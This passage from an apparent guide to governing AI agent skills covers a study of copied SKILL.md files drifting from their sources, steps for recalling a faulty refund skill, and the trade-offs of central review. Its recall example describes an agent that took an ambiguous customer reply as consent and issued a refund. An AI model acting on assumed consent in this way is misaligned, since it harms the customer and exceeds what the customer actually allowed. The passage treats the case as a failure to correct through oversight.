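Here a and b are the lengths of the two texts in characters, and L is the length of the longest series of characters that occurs in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Identical texts score 1. The researchers counted a pair as a copy if it scored 0.1 or more. When they checked by hand, 28 of 30 pairs between 0.1 and 0.3 were real copies, and none of 30 pairs below 0.1 was.

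They found 2,462 copies of software engineering skills and followed their history:

| What happened | Copies |
|---|---|
| Copied almost word for word (similarity of about 0.99 or more) | 1,841 (75%) |
| Altered when copied | 621 (25%) |
| Never changed after copying | 1,295 (53%) |
| … and the source changed later | about 520 |
| Changed after copying, and the source changed too | 689 |
| … and the copy didn't take over the source's change | 429 |

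Altogether, about 950 copies (39 per cent) either lacked a later change to their source or had diverged from it. Some of those changes may have been trivial, but a correction to a dangerous rule would not have reached these copies either.

A nearly identical copy can still contain a different rule. Changing "200 euros" to "900 euros" in a 5,000-character SKILL.md replaces one character and leaves a similarity of 0.9998. The shop can use the formula to find copies of refund-request, but it then has to compare them line by line.

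Copies can also lose information that would help to trace them. In 33 of the 188 altered copies the researchers examined, people had edited the details of origin and distribution, typically by deleting the licence and the author's name. Rules about dealing with the user, such as asking for confirmation, changed in only 1.6 per cent of the altered copies, so if rule (b) is badly worded, nearly everyone who copies the skill will copy the mistake.

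Of the 180 skills read closely, 45 per cent contained prohibitions. In a further sample of 256 skills with no known source, hard constraints changed over time in 28 per cent, mostly through new prohibitions. Additions of all kinds outnumbered removals by about six to one in these skills. Maintenance thus tends to make skills longer, and the more rules a skill contains, the harder it is for an agent to follow them all.

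The study covers only public projects, and a company with a central server may see fewer stray copies. But the study's method also misses copies that somebody renamed or largely rewrote. A company that searches for copies of its own skill only by name will also miss renamed copies.

### Recalling a faulty version

Suppose a customer complains that she never agreed to her refund. The trace shows that she had written "OK, but what about my voucher?" and that the agent took this as consent. The shop decides to recall version 1.3.0, which it had released without the consent button for refunds under 50 euros. It should act in this order:

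1. Take issue_refund away from the agent. This works whichever copy of the skill the agent has loaded.
2. Disable the version in the registry, so that nobody can install it again.
3. End the running sessions, because those agents may already have the old text in their context.
4. Search repositories and employees' computers for copies, by name, hash and similar text. Trent mentions tools from the security company StepSecurity that list the skills on developers' machines.
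5. Use the logs to find every refund made with this version, and contact the customers where necessary.
6. Release a corrected version, starting again with the draft stage.

Going back to version 1.2.0 may be quicker than step 6. In Google's registry, an administrator can go back to an earlier version with one click. But the old version may contain a refund limit that the shop has since lowered, and it may not have been tested with the current model. The owner should check for both problems first.

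The names of registry states can mislead people in a hurry. In Google's registry, agents can still load a "deprecated" skill, though they get a warning with it, so the right state for a dangerous skill is "disabled". Deleting the skill is worse than disabling it because deletion erases the whole revision history, which the organisation needs to find out what went wrong. In AWS's registry, "deprecated" removes the record from search but does not affect copies that people have already installed.

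For tier 4 skills, the shop should practise a recall with a harmless version before the full release. It can add a marker sentence to the skill, withdraw that version and measure how long it takes to stop appearing in the logs.

### Central approval, delay and local copies

With a central review, someone other than the author reads each skill, two teams don't build the same thing, and everyone knows where to find the current version. But the review can become a bottleneck. If employees propose 12 skills a week and the reviewers can handle 10, 52 skills will be waiting after half a year, and a new proposal will wait more than five weeks for review.

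Many people won't wait that long. They can put the skill in a personal folder or paste its text into a chat, and the organisation then has the risk without a record of it. Writing for Port, Peles (2026) reports in *Why every engineering org needs an agentic registry* that the teams doing the most work with agents are also the quickest to lose track of that work. Port sells a product that addresses this problem, but the observation is plausible.

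Strict control is therefore more useful for tools than for text. An employee can copy the instructions of refund-request in seconds, but if the payment system lets only the reviewed agent call issue_refund, the private copy can't issue refunds. The tiers also shorten the queue. If half of the 12 weekly proposals are in tier 1 and software approves them, the reviewers have six left and no backlog.

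Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise offers another compromise. Employees can write skills for themselves, and an administrator reviews a skill only when its author wants to share it. This is sensible for tiers 1 and 2. A private skill in tier 4 can do as much damage as a shared one, so the shop shouldn't exempt it from review.

Trent considers a Git repository, a table and a review checklist sufficient for managing the skills of a single team with fewer than ten. He recommends a private registry when several teams share skills, when skills contain scripts or pre-approved tools, or when unapproved copies start to appear. Such copies can show the owner where the approved version falls short. If three employees have each added a rule for gift vouchers to their own copy of the refund-request skill, the next approved version should probably include one.
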